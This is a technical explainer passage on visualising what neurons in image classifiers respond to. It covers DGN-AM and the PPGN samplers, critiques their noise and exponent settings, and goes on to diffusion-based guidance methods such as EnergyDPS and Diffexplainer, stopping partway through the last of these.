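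L = ‖G(h) − x‖² + ‖E₁(G(h)) − E₁(x)‖² + L_adv

The first part compares pixels. The second compares the features that E₁ computes at pool5, the last pooling layer before fc6. The third is an adversarial loss, −log D(G(h)), where D(G(h)) is the probability that a discriminator assigns to the image being a real photograph. The discriminator trains alongside the generator.

A code of 4,096 numbers can't record every detail of a photograph, so many slightly different photographs have nearly the same code. If the loss compared only pixels, the generator would output their blurry average, as a DAE does. The discriminator can identify such an average as fake, so the adversarial loss pushes the output towards a sharp image.

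The adversarial loss alone has a different weakness, because a generator could satisfy it by producing the same few convincing images for every code. Nguyen and colleagues argue in the PPGN paper that the reconstruction losses counteract this by requiring each output to match a particular photograph.

To visualise a neuron, DGN-AM solves

maximise a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ over all codes h

with λ = 0.005. Backpropagation computes the gradient at the pixels, ∇ₓa, and then carries it back through the generator:

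∇ₕ a(G(h)) = Jᵀ ∇ₓa

Here J is the table of derivatives of the pixel values with respect to the entries of the code. The gradient for one entry is therefore a sum of pixel gradients, weighted by how much that entry changes each pixel. If an entry changes thousands of pixels at once, the search can make that change in one step. The 4,096 code entries offer few ways to produce static, which would require a separate change to each of the 154,587 pixel values.

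Nguyen and colleagues also kept each entry of the code between zero and three standard deviations of its activation on photographs, a crude prior that improved the images substantially. They chose the remaining settings by random search, keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image excited its neuron and how recognisable the image was.

They compared generators trained on codes from four layers. Codes from the third and fifth convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, much like those from hand-made priors. The two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, gave coherent objects, and fc6 gave the best images. Generators rebuild photographs more accurately from lower layers, but a photograph's code already describes a consistent layout, while activation maximisation has to build one from scratch. A feature that covers only a small patch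 doesn't record whether the picture contains one robin or four. The convolutional codes also have many more entries, which may make the search harder.

### Tests of DGN-AM

The generator was trained only on ImageNet photographs, so it might not have been able to generate images of anything else. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues visualised an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, which contains 2.5 million photographs of 205 types of scene. The images were about as convincing as those for ImageNet classes. For a network that recognises human activities in video frames, the images were decent but less sharp. That network was a heavily modified CaffeNet, and its training videos differed from ImageNet in subject, so either difference could be the reason.

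The classifier's architecture seems to affect image quality by itself. GoogLeNet and ResNet were also trained on ImageNet but are deeper than CaffeNet, and their images were worse. ResNet, the less similar of the two to CaffeNet, had the worst images. But depth could also weaken the gradient on its way back to the code. In either case, a poor image of a ResNet neuron is not good evidence that the neuron has learned something less clear.

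The generator could also have memorised its training photographs. To check, Nguyen and colleagues took a sample of synthetic images and found the nearest training photograph of the same class for each, measuring distance in pixels and in each of the classifier's eight layers. They saw no sign of copying.

They also tested whether the generator always imposes natural colours and layouts. They trained three classifiers, each on the 1,000 ImageNet classes plus 1,000 altered copies of those classes. For the altered copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them at random for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator produced normal-looking images for the normal classes, and images with cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail for the altered ones.

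The generator can therefore produce images very different from the photographs it was trained on. This makes it more useful for studying neurons, but the generator alone doesn't confine the search to natural images. When Nguyen and colleagues later connected a PPGN to a captioning network, some results were again fooling images, unrecognisable pictures with high-scoring captions. They suggest that the captioning network is easy to fool, and that gradients from different words of a caption may conflict.

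### One composition per class

DGN-AM tends to return the same kind of picture for a neuron, whatever code it starts from. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produced close-ups of a single plant with two or three flowers against a green background. These pictures closely resemble the nine training photographs that activate the neuron most, but photographs picked at random from the class vary much more.

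For some classes, the generated pictures have no clear composition. Many dog neurons, for example, produced patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this reflects the variety of the training photographs. They estimated that only 2% of the "school bus" photographs and 4% of the "Irish terrier" photographs show the whole object in a typical pose. The figure for "table lamp" was 31%, and the generated pictures for that class usually show a complete lamp.

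To check this, they took five such classes, moved the typical photographs from each into a new class, and trained a new classifier. Maximising the neurons for the new classes produced images of whole buses with wheels and windows, and of terriers standing on their feet. So the generator could produce these compositions, but when a neuron responded to a mixture of pictures, the search didn't show the separate kinds.

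Exciting a second neuron at the same time can give more variety. For example, combining "prison" with "candles" gave a night scene outside a prison. However, the result depends on the choice of second neuron and does not show which pictures are common. PPGNs are instead designed to sample the codes, which requires a prior that describes how likely each code is.

### A denoising autoencoder on the codes

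PPGNs apply the earlier probabilistic framework to codes:

p(h|y) ∝ p(h) p(y|G(h))

If p(h) is the density of codes that real photographs produce, a code drawn from it and passed through the generator gives the reconstruction of a typical photograph. The L2 penalty in DGN-AM corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the codes, which has a single mode.

PPGN-h replaces this Gaussian with a learned prior. Nguyen and colleagues trained a DAE with seven fully connected layers, which narrows from 4,096 units to 500 and widens again. They added noise of σ = 1 to the codes, about 10% of the mean activation in fc6. Larger networks did no better. The update rule is the one for pixels with the code in place of the image:

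hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁(R(hₜ) − hₜ) + ε₂ ∇ₕ log p(y|G(hₜ)) + N(0, ε₃²)

With multipliers of (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵), the chain mixed faster than PPGN-x, but the images looked much like those from DGN-AM and still lacked quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the DAE modelled the codes poorly.

The multipliers could also be responsible. Under the PPGN exponent formula, they raise the prior to the power 200,000 and the classifier's probability to the power 20 billion. This gives the classifier 100,000 times its correct weight relative to the prior, compared with about 153 times in PPGN-x. Nguyen and colleagues say that ε₁ and ε₃ can be scaled up or down together, and here they reduced both to 10⁻⁵. But the exponent depends on ε₁/ε₃², so scaling both down by 100,000 multiplies the prior's exponent by 100,000. With ε₃ at 10⁻⁵, ε₁ would have to fall to 10⁻¹⁰ to leave the exponent unchanged.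 These settings make the chain behave more like an optimiser, so PPGN-h is a weak test of whether a DAE can sample codes.

### The generator and encoder as one autoencoder

The next two variants do without a separate DAE. The generator turns a code into an image, and the encoder turns that image back into a code, so together they form an autoencoder for codes:

R(h) = E(G(h))

Gradient ascent can produce a code h that no image has, for example because it combines features that never occur together. The generator G still produces an image from h, and the encoder E computes that image's code. The correction E(G(h)) − h moves h towards this new code, which makes the features consistent with an actual image.

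The encoder and generator do not yet form a DAE, because the original training neither added noise to the codes nor penalised errors in the rebuilt codes. For Joint PPGN-h, Nguyen and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and retrained the generator with noise added to the pixels (σ = 1), the pool5 features (σ = 4) and the fc6 codes (σ = 1). They also added a fourth loss, the squared error of the rebuilt code. Higher noise levels made training unstable.

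Noiseless Joint PPGN-h keeps the three original losses and adds no noise during training. Its generator is trained the same way as the one in the PPGN paper's rerun of DGN-AM, so the two samplers differ only in whether they use the correction E(G(h)) − h.

| Sampler | Correction to the code and its training | (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) | Images | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGN-AM, rerun | None | (0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Realistic, but with one composition | Same image over many steps |
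| PPGN-h | Seven-layer DAE; noise of 1 on the codes; 100,000 updates | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵) | Similar to DGN-AM | Faster than PPGN-x, but no clear gain over DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder; four losses; noise at three levels | (10⁻⁵, 1), with the training noise at all three levels | Better than DGN-AM and PPGN-h | Fastest |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder; three losses; no noise; one million updates | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Best | Slightly slower than Joint PPGN-h |

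The last two columns are judgements by eye, from chains for "planetarium" and "kite". The DGN-AM images here look slightly worse than the original ones because the rerun uses a constant step size and drops the original penalty on the code. Nguyen and colleagues made these changes to allow long chains.

All three PPGN variants use the same ε₁, but their corrections may differ in length and therefore in influence. A DAE trained with noise of 1 makes fairly small corrections to codes like those it trained on. The original generator had no loss that kept the rebuilt code E(G(h)) close to h, so the correction E(G(h)) − h could be much longer. Joint PPGN-h and its noiseless version may have mixed faster than PPGN-h partly because they took longer steps. Nguyen and colleagues report a sweep of ε₁ only for the noiseless version, so this possibility remains open.

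The noise in Joint PPGN-h raises another problem. If each step added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every entry of the code, the accumulated noise would have a standard deviation of 2 after four steps and about 14 after 200. The mean activation is only about 10, and a correction multiplied by 10⁻⁵ could hardly undo that much noise. Perhaps the noise affects only the copy of the code that passes through the networks, not the stored code, but then the chain isn't the Langevin sampler that the update rule describes.

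### Where the image quality comes from

Nguyen and colleagues tested which losses matter by training generators with different combinations of them and having each generator reconstruct photographs from their codes. This involved no sampling, so differences in the results come from the generator alone. Removing the adversarial loss made the images blurrier. Comparing features at pool5 gave better images than comparing them at fc6 or at both layers. A loss on fc6 features mainly rewards matching high-level content, and an image can match that content even if its details look wrong.

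*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to adversarially trained generators, also calls the adversarial loss crucial to the quality of PPGN images. It describes PPGNs as "not yet well understood" and says most advice on their design is based on observation rather than theory. Since DGN-AM already produced realistic images using an adversarially trained generator without a learned prior on the codes, the generator probably accounts for most of the improvement over PPGN-x.

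Working with fc6 codes also has a drawback. When Nguyen and colleagues covered a 100 by 100 pixel patch of a photograph and had the PPGN fill it in, the new content usually made sense but often didn't join up with the surrounding pixels. They attribute this to fc6, which mostly records overall structure and leaves out local detail. The match improved when they added a penalty on differences between the generated image and the visible part of the photograph. In activation maximisation, fine detail in an image may therefore come from the generator, even when the code was chosen to excite the neuron.

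### Does the best variant sample at all?

Noiseless Joint PPGN-h adds noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁷ at each step. Neural networks usually store numbers in single precision, with about seven significant digits, so adding 10⁻¹⁷ to an activation near 1 leaves it unchanged. The same would happen in double precision, where numbers just above 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. Entries that are exactly zero do change, but far too little to affect the image.

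The published rule may be incomplete. In the *Supplementary materials* (2017) to the PPGN paper, Nguyen and colleagues mention a constant learning rate without giving its value, so their program may multiply the whole step by another factor. This would barely affect the argument, because the noise would still be a trillion times smaller than the contribution of a correction of size 1.

The exponent formula leads to the same conclusion. It gives the classifier's probability an exponent of 2 × 10³⁴, compared with 305 in PPGN-x. With an exponent this large, the chain is in effect an optimiser following two drifts, so different images must come from different starting codes or different points along its path.

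Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a proper sampler needs noise. They tried five noise levels from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹⁷, and the smallest gave the best images. They consider this unsurprising for an autoencoder trained without noise. But the theoretical reason for treating the correction as a score no longer applies, because the identity that links a DAE to the score requires training with Gaussian noise and a squared error on the rebuilt code, and this variant uses neither.

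They do offer some evidence that the generator and encoder behave like a DAE. When they added noise of up to 20% of the mean activation to the codes of photographs, the generated images stayed much the same. They suggest that the adversarial loss might cause this by pushing many codes towards the same realistic images. However, a generator can be insensitive to small changes in a code without producing a correction that points towards more probable codes.

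The previous section's experiment, which used this variant and varied the learned prior's multiplier, ε₁, provides better evidence that the correction is useful. The chain moved between planetariums for values of ε₁ from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ but stopped when ε₁ was zero. The generator, the classifier and the noise stayed the same, so the movement must depend on the correction.

However, the correction doesn't have to be a score to produce this result. The gradient of the log-softmax shrinks as the class probability approaches 1, so without a correction, a chain that has reached a convincing planetarium almost stops moving. A correction keeps the code drifting, and the classifier term pulls it back whenever the class probability falls. This would also explain how a correction with a multiplier of 10⁻⁵ can compete with a classifier term with a multiplier of 1.

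If the correction were the exact gradient of a log density, a noiseless chain with small steps would climb to a peak and stop. If the chain kept wandering, there would have to be another cause, such as steps that are too large or a rotational component in the corrections. Training doesn't force the joint Jacobian of the generator and encoder to be symmetric, so a rotational component is quite possible. It could produce a varied series of planetarium images, but there would be no reason to expect each kind to appear in proportion to its probability.

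Running two chains from the same code with different random numbers could show whether the noise matters. If both produced the same images, the chain would be deterministic for practical purposes. A second experiment could replace the learned correction with an arbitrary vector of the same length. This would show whether any steady drift moves the chain from one planetarium image to another, and whether the images stay realistic without the learned correction.

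### How diverse are the images?

Nguyen and colleagues compared their best variant with AC-GAN on three measures. AC-GAN is an adversarially trained generator that takes the class as an input, and it had produced the largest images of ImageNet classes until then. Inception accuracy is the share of images that Inception, a separate ImageNet classifier, assigns to the intended class. The Inception score is high if the classifier assigns a high probability to one class for each image and its predictions cover many classes. MS-SSIM measures how similar two images are in structure at several scales, so a lower value between images of the same class means more diversity.

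| Images | Width in pixels | Inception accuracy | Inception score | MS-SSIM | Classes more diverse than ImageNet's least diverse class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| PPGN | 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 | 10.1% | – | – | 847 |

The PPGN images are much easier to recognise than those from AC-GAN, but accuracy favours a method that searches for images with a high class probability. The search uses AlexNet and the test uses Inception, but both networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs and may rely on some of the same features. A method that returned the same perfect image every time for each class could also reach 100% accuracy and a very high Inception score.

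The PPGN does less well on the last two columns, the only ones that measure variety within a class. Its images are more alike than real photographs, and at equal size fewer of its classes than AC-GAN's pass the diversity threshold. A visual comparison of 60 random photographs of volcanoes with 60 PPGN images gave the same impression. One would expect this gap from a sampler with extreme exponents, although a generator that draws only one picture for each code would also contribute.

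The claim that PPGNs are more diverse than DGN-AM rests on visual comparison, since the published scores don't include DGN-AM. The difference is easy to see for "cardoon" and the other classes shown. In a larger set for "volcano", the PPGN generated dormant and erupting volcanoes with one or two peaks, above forests or glaciers, under skies from midday blue to black. To make this set, Nguyen and colleagues ran ten chains of 200 steps each, discarded images with a class probability below 0.97, and picked 400 of the rest at random. Some of the variety may come from the ten starting points instead of from movement within a chain.

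### Hidden neurons

Hidden neurons are a harder test, because the classifier's labels don't determine what these neurons detect. Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM with an earlier method that starts from averages of photographs and applies a total variation penalty. The two methods often indicated the same role for a neuron. DGN-AM gave more realistic colours and textures, but it did badly on the faces of people and animals. In a scene classifier, its images showed that a neuron known to respond to television screens also responds to people on television.

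Nguyen and colleagues used Noiseless Joint PPGN-h to examine the face detector from the previous section and another neuron in the same layer, which earlier work had identified as a text detector. They again ran ten chains of 200 steps and picked 400 images that passed the 0.97 filter. The results for the face detector included human faces from several angles, with and without hats, as well as the dog faces, masks and houses already mentioned. A few images, such as a patch of green above a flesh-coloured area, barely resembled faces. The images for the text detector were also more varied than those from earlier methods.

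This variety is useful even if the chain doesn't sample correctly. Each image that passes the filter excites the neuron much more than it excites the other channels at the same position, so the houses do show how the network responds to these synthetic pictures. Testing whether the neuron also responds to real houses would require showing the network photographs of houses with similar windows. The number of houses among the 400 images is a poor measure of how often houses excite the neuron in practice, because it also depends on the starting codes, the path of each chain and the filter.

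## Do diffusion models remove the blur and the slow mixing?

A diffusion model is a denoising autoencoder trained at many noise levels instead of one. It makes an image by starting from pure noise and lowering the noise level step by step. This removes the blur that affected PPGN-x. It also greatly reduces the mixing problem, because each image comes from its own run and no chain has to move from one kind of picture to another. Adding a target neuron brings back some of these problems, because the usual method only approximates the intended density, and a strong neuron term can again confine the samples to one kind of picture.

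### One network for many noise levels

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, gave their network two inputs, a noisy image x and its noise level σ. For each training example, a program picks a clean image u and adds noise at one of the levels, and the network estimates the score of the data density blurred at that level. Written in terms of the reconstruction R(x, σ), the loss is, up to a constant factor, the average over all noise levels of

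E ‖R(u + ε, σ) − u‖² / σ²

This is the earlier DAE loss, applied at many noise levels. Dividing by σ² keeps the high noise levels, where errors are largest, from dominating training.

Song and Ermon used ten noise levels, from 1 down to 0.01, for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each level is about 0.6 times the previous one. PPGN-x had a single level, which would be about 0.1 on this scale.

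Most later diffusion models differ in two details. They shrink the image as they add noise, so a noisy image is

x = √ᾱ u + √(1 − ᾱ) ε

where ε is now noise of standard deviation 1, and ᾱ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise takes over. Their networks also estimate the noise ε instead of the clean image. Neither detail changes the principle. Dividing x by √ᾱ gives an ordinary noisy image with σ = √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ), so ᾱ = 0.5 corresponds to σ = 1 and ᾱ = 0.0001 to σ = 100. Subtracting the estimated noise then gives an estimate of the clean image. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, note that the usual diffusion loss equals the denoising form of score matching up to a constant.

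### Lowering the noise step by step

Song and Ermon wanted to sample images with Langevin steps and a learned score, much as PPGN-x would without its classifier. They identified the two obstacles described earlier: the score is learned poorly in low-density regions, and sampling mixes slowly across them.

They demonstrated both problems with a mixture of two Gaussians in the plane, centred at (−5, −5) and (5, 5), with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A network trained to estimate the score was reliable only near the two centres. Even with the exact score, Langevin sampling gave the wrong proportions, because the share of samples at each centre depends mostly on where the chains start.

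Their remedy, annealed Langevin sampling, works as follows:

1. Start from random pixels and set σ to the highest level.
2. Take 100 Langevin steps with the score for this level.
3. Move to the next lower level, reduce the step size in proportion to σ², and continue from the current image.
4. Stop after the lowest level.

At the highest noise level, the blurred density has few barriers and training has covered nearly all the places a chain might visit, so the chain easily finds the regions of high density. Neighbouring levels differ only slightly, so an image that is typical at one level is a good starting point for the next, where the score is accurate around it. In the test with two Gaussians, sampling with ten levels from σ = 10 to σ = 0.1 recovered the correct proportions. At σ = 10 the two peaks have merged into one, so the chain's starting point no longer matters.

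The step sizes also keep drift and noise in the right balance, which PPGN-x did not. With Song and Ermon's settings for images, each step applies a tenth of the DAE's correction and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45σ. By the exponent formula for the PPGN rule, this gives the prior the correct exponent of 1, whereas PPGN-x squared the density.

The images also end up sharp because the noise is lowered gradually. For the pixel whose clean value is −1 or 1, the best reconstruction at σ = 1.2 turns 0.9 into 0.55, and repeating it at that noise level leads to grey. If the noise instead falls to 0.8 and then to 0.5, the next two outputs are 0.70 and 0.99. The early estimates are averages, but they only guide the image, and later steps with less noise settle on one of the candidates.

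The lowest noise level determines how much detail is permanently lost. It is about 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 255, a tenth of the PPGN-x level, so two equally likely images now merge only if they are less than about 5 apart. The faint speck from the earlier example moves the image by 35, so it would survive. The remaining noise is almost invisible, and *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) mentions a final denoising step that can remove it.

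A low noise level alone is not enough. When Song and Ermon trained a network only at σ = 0.01 and ran an ordinary Langevin chain, they got no reasonable images, because the network had learned nothing about the regions the chain had to pass through at the start. With all ten levels, the method reached an Inception score of 8.87 on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, slightly above the 8.80 of the best earlier model trained without class labels. It did less well on FID, which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), scoring 25.3 against 18.9 for the best of the other models trained without class labels. The images are tiny, but the method needed no adversarial loss, which had produced much of the sharpness in the later PPGNs.

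### A fresh run for every image

Bengio and colleagues' chains for DAEs, including those with walkback, often start close to a training image and then have to move between modes. Song and Ermon say this is a main difference from their method, which starts every image from unstructured noise. Runs of their method with different random numbers are independent, so 400 images from separate runs are 400 independent samples.

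Generating each image with a fresh run can take more computation than drawing images from one long chain. With 100 steps at each of ten noise levels, a fresh run takes 1,000 passes through the network. A chain whose successive images have a correlation of 0.99 produces the equivalent of one independent image about every 200 steps, or 200 passes. But such a chain may never leave its first mode, whereas each fresh run has a new chance of reaching the others.

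The mixing problem has changed form, though. The concern is now whether the runs divide among the modes in the right proportions, rather than how long a chain takes to cross a barrier. This depends on the score at intermediate noise levels. In Dennehy and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, a poor sequence of levels gave the wrong proportions.

The highest noise level also matters. If unrelated photographs typically differ by about 60 per pixel value, as assumed earlier, two CIFAR-10 images are about 13 apart with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Their modes would merge only above σ = 6.5, but Song and Ermon started at σ = 1, so their runs may have begun with separate modes and relied on varied starting points. Models that scale the pixel values almost to zero as they add noise avoid this, because practically every image looks the same at their highest noise level.

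### Guidance through the clean estimate

Guidance means adding the gradient of a neuron or classifier to each step of a diffusion sampler. For a class y, the score at a given noise level becomes

∇log p_σ(x) + λ ∇log p_σ(y|x)

where λ is a weight. This is the PPGN sum of two gradients, but p_σ(y|x) is now the probability of the class given a noisy image. Classifier guidance in its original form therefore needs a classifier trained on noisy images at every level.

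A network under study has usually seen only clean images, and retraining it on noisy ones would replace it with a different network. For models of real neurons the difficulty is greater still. As Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, explain, researchers would have to show noisy images to the animals to collect suitable training data. They instead apply the neuron to the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image. The guidance term is then

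β ∇ₓ a(R(x, σ))

where a is the activation and β its weight. To compute it, a program runs the diffusion model on the noisy image and the target network on the resulting estimate. It then backpropagates the activation through both networks to the noisy image.

The second half of that backward pass also suppresses the uncoordinated changes that produce fooling images. By the chain rule, the gradient reaching the noisy image is Jᵀ∇a, where J is the denoiser's Jacobian. In the earlier example with two Gaussian pixels and σ = 1, the denoiser keeps 80% of the shared brightness and 1% of the contrast, and it scales the neuron's gradient by the same factors. The suppression weakens as the noise falls, with half of the contrast gradient passing through at σ = 0.1 and nearly all of it at σ = 0.01. Any unnatural fine pattern that increases the neuron's activation would thus be most likely to enter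 during the last steps, when only the prior's score counteracts it.

Early in a run, the clean estimate is a blurry average of many possible pictures, and a network trained on sharp photographs may respond to it unpredictably.

### Why the sum of gradients misses the target

Suppose the aim is to sample from p(x) exp(βa(x)), the density that Zhou and colleagues proposed for hidden features. A diffusion sampler needs the score of this density after blurring. Blurring gives

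∫ p(u) exp(βa(u)) N(x; u, σ²) du = p_σ(x) · E[exp(βa(u)) | x]

where the expectation covers all clean images u that could have produced x. The correct guidance term is therefore

∇ log E[exp(βa(u)) | x]

Guidance at the clean estimate replaces the correct term with β∇a(R(x, σ)). Since R(x, σ) is the average of the possible clean images, this computes one activation, for the average image, while the correct term computes an activation for each image and then averages. If a noisy image could come from a face looking left or one looking right, a face detector may respond to both pictures but not to their average.

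The pixel with clean values −1 and 1 shows how far apart the two terms can be. Let the activation be the pixel value itself and σ = 1:

| β | Noisy value x | Correct guidance | Guidance at the clean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | −2 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | −2 | 1.96 | 0.35 |

The approximation is close when guidance is weak, but with strong guidance it can be too strong in some places and too weak in others. With β = 5, the target density makes 1 about 22,000 times as likely as −1, so practically every run should end at 1. At x = 0 the approximate term pushes towards 1 five times as hard as it should. At x = −2 the denoiser's output is already close to −1 and hardly changes with x, so the guidance is less than a fifth of what it should be. Some runs may therefore end at −1.

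Du and colleagues analysed a related problem, sampling from the product of two diffusion models' densities. Adding the models' scores at each noise level gives the score of the product of the blurred densities, but sampling requires the score of the blurred product. The two are the same only when there is no noise. In a two-dimensional test, the average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product was −6.5. Using more noise levels, which took more computation, raised it only to −2.9.

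Du and colleagues keep the summed score but change the sampler. The sum is the correct score for a sequence of densities that ends at the desired product, but an ordinary diffusion sampler is designed for a different sequence. They therefore take several Langevin steps at each noise level before moving to the next. This raised the log-likelihood in the test to 1.8, with the same amount of computation as the version with more levels. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo raised it to 2.4.

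They also trained a diffusion model whose score is the gradient of an explicit function. Its arrows cannot swirl, and differences in the function give the density ratios that an accept step needs. They tested all of this on ImageNet photographs 128 pixels wide, guiding the samples with a classifier trained on noisy images:

| Sampler | Images assigned to the intended class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 18.6% | 30.5 |
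| With Langevin steps at each level | 65.8% | 30.5 |
| With Hamiltonian steps | 89.9% | 26.9 |
| Explicit function, Hamiltonian steps and accept step | 94.6% | 30.5 |

The gain in accuracy is large, but the ordinary sampler's poor result in the first row is puzzling. If a classifier gives exact probabilities for noisy images and has a weight of 1, Bayes' rule holds at every noise level, so the sum of the scores needs no correction. Errors in the learned networks may therefore explain part of the poor result, and the extra steps may help to correct them.

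The same remedy should in principle work for a neuron applied to the clean estimate. At each noise level, the combined score is that of the density p_σ(x) exp(βa(R(x, σ))), and as σ goes to zero, R(x, σ) approaches x and the density approaches the target. Du and colleagues report that their samplers need up to five times as much computation as ordinary diffusion sampling, and the explicit function doubles both memory and computation. Extra steps also depend on mixing. They can move an image to another mode at high noise levels, but at low levels the barriers between modes return, so the steps can no longer correct the proportion of images in each mode.

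Another option is to learn the correct guidance term. Zhou and colleagues discuss contrastive energy prediction, a 2023 method by Lu and others that trains a network to estimate that term from noisy images. The method requires new training for each activation and each value of β. Since a layer may have thousands of features, Zhou and colleagues consider this too much training and accept the approximation.

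### EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues' own sampler, EnergyDPS (May 2026), applies guidance at the clean estimate to the target p(x) exp(βa(x)). Its prior is a diffusion model trained on ImageNet that doesn't take a class as input. The procedure for one image is:

1. Draw an image of pure Gaussian noise.
2. Run the diffusion model on the current image and compute the clean estimate.
3. Compute the feature's activation on that estimate and backpropagate it to the current noisy image.
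4. Take an ordinary diffusion step. The new image is a weighted sum of the current image and the clean estimate, plus fresh noise.
5. Add the gradient from step 3, multiplied by β and a step size.
6. Return to step 2 until the noise level reaches zero.

They first tested it on a mixture of four Gaussians in the plane, where the exact scores are known. They compared it with picking the highest-scoring points from a sample and with optimisation under a penalty, after adjusting each method to the same average activation. EnergyDPS stayed closest to the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is a sensible test because of an identity for this kind of target. If a density q has the same average activation as the target q_β, then

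KL(q, p) = KL(q, q_β) + KL(q_β, p)

The last term is the same for every method, so the method closest to the prior is also closest to the target. But no one can calculate these divergences for photographs.

The main experiments used DINOv3, a vision model that learns general representations of images. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder on one of DINOv3's middle layers. A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activations using a large set of features, of which only a few (here 64) are active at once. In a small comparison, the language model GPT-5.4 rated how clearly sets of four EnergyDPS images showed a common concept, from 1 to 4. The average rating was 2.90 for 100 features and 2.24 for 100 neurons.

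Each feature has an activation at 16 by 16 positions in the image. The sampler's a(x) is 0.3 times the largest of these plus 0.7 times the average over all positions, with negative values counted as zero. When a(x) exceeds a chosen cap c, the sampler switches the guidance off for that step. Apart from the approximation already described, this changes the target to

p(x) exp(β min(a(x), c))

so that activations above the cap earn no further reward. It is a sensible precaution against extreme images, but the result is no longer quite the density in the theory.

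EnergyDPS was compared with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen features. MACO optimises an image directly for 1,000 steps, while DiffExplainer optimises a prompt for a text-to-image model. Each method was tuned to reach activations similar to those produced by the four ImageNet photographs that excite the feature most.

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
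| QualiCLIP (image quality) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM (image quality) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating, published average | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Rating by GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Rating by Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Seconds per image | 48 | 217 | 96 |
| Graphics memory (MiB) | 7,765 | 26,471 | 14,567 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM measure image quality automatically, without a reference image. On NRQM, EnergyDPS scored well above MACO and almost level with DiffExplainer, though the paper's text reverses this. On features from a later layer, EnergyDPS's lead over MACO on QualiCLIP disappeared (0.4283 against 0.4274), but it still did much better on NRQM.

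Four people rated sets of four images from 1 (no visible common concept) to 4 (a very clear one), without knowing which method had made them. The published averages match the scores of only the first three raters. Averaging all four gives 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, so EnergyDPS still scores highest, but the order of the other two changes. The raters also disagreed about the size of its advantage. One rater's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02.

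All four raters preferred EnergyDPS, which is good evidence, even from so few people, that its images are easier to interpret. However, the ratings measure whether a concept is visible, not whether it is the one that excites the feature.

The times in the table are for a single H100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor. At 96 seconds per image, generating four images for each of 10,000 features would take about 44 days. Searching all of ImageNet for the best photographs took 4,252 seconds per sample. Zhou and colleagues list the many diffusion steps as a limitation and suggest samplers with fewer steps as future work.

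### What strong guidance brings back

Stronger guidance moves the samples away from the prior. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 images at each of three guidance strengths and compared them with unguided images using KID, a distance between two sets of images computed from a classifier's features. The three strengths gave average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2, with distances of 30, 49 and 65. Two sets of unguided images were 0.3 apart. Much of this shift is intended, since images that excite a feature ought to differ from random photographs, but KID can't separate that part from errors of the approximation.

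The target distribution can also reduce diversity. Suppose one kind of picture gives a feature an activation of 16 and another kind gives 15. The factor exp(βa) favours the first kind by a ratio of 2.7 when β = 1, 148 when β = 5, and 22,000 when β = 10. At high β, even a perfect sampler would return almost only the first kind, just as the large exponents in PPGNs almost removed the weaker modes. Starting each image from fresh noise doesn't help, because nearly every run would still end in the same mode.

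In a possible example from Zhou and colleagues, the images for one feature at low activations contained green surfaces and white lines, like a tennis court, and often no ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared in all of them and the surroundings varied more. The weaker images show that the court also contributes to the activation, though the feature would look like a ball detector from the strongest images alone. Sampling at several strengths can reveal this, but it multiplies the computation needed.

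Strong guidance can also bring back the problem of poor scores far from the data. The diffusion model was trained to remove Gaussian noise from photographs, and this noise rarely moves an image by more than 3σ in any one direction. If guidance pushes the image by 10σ along the neuron's gradient, the next denoising step receives an input unlike anything in training and may make errors that later steps can't correct. Limiting the guidance reduces this risk, which is one benefit of the cap in EnergyDPS. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues limit it more strictly, by rescaling the gradient to length 1 at every step. Their sampler then no longer targets p(x) exp(βa(x)), because a steep rise in activation has the same influence as a shallow one.

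### Searching for a prompt instead

Text-to-image diffusion models offer another route, in which the search changes the text prompt and leaves the sampler alone. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimise a soft prompt, a short list of vectors that take the place of words and need not correspond to any real ones. They look for the prompt t that maximises

E[a(G(z, t))]

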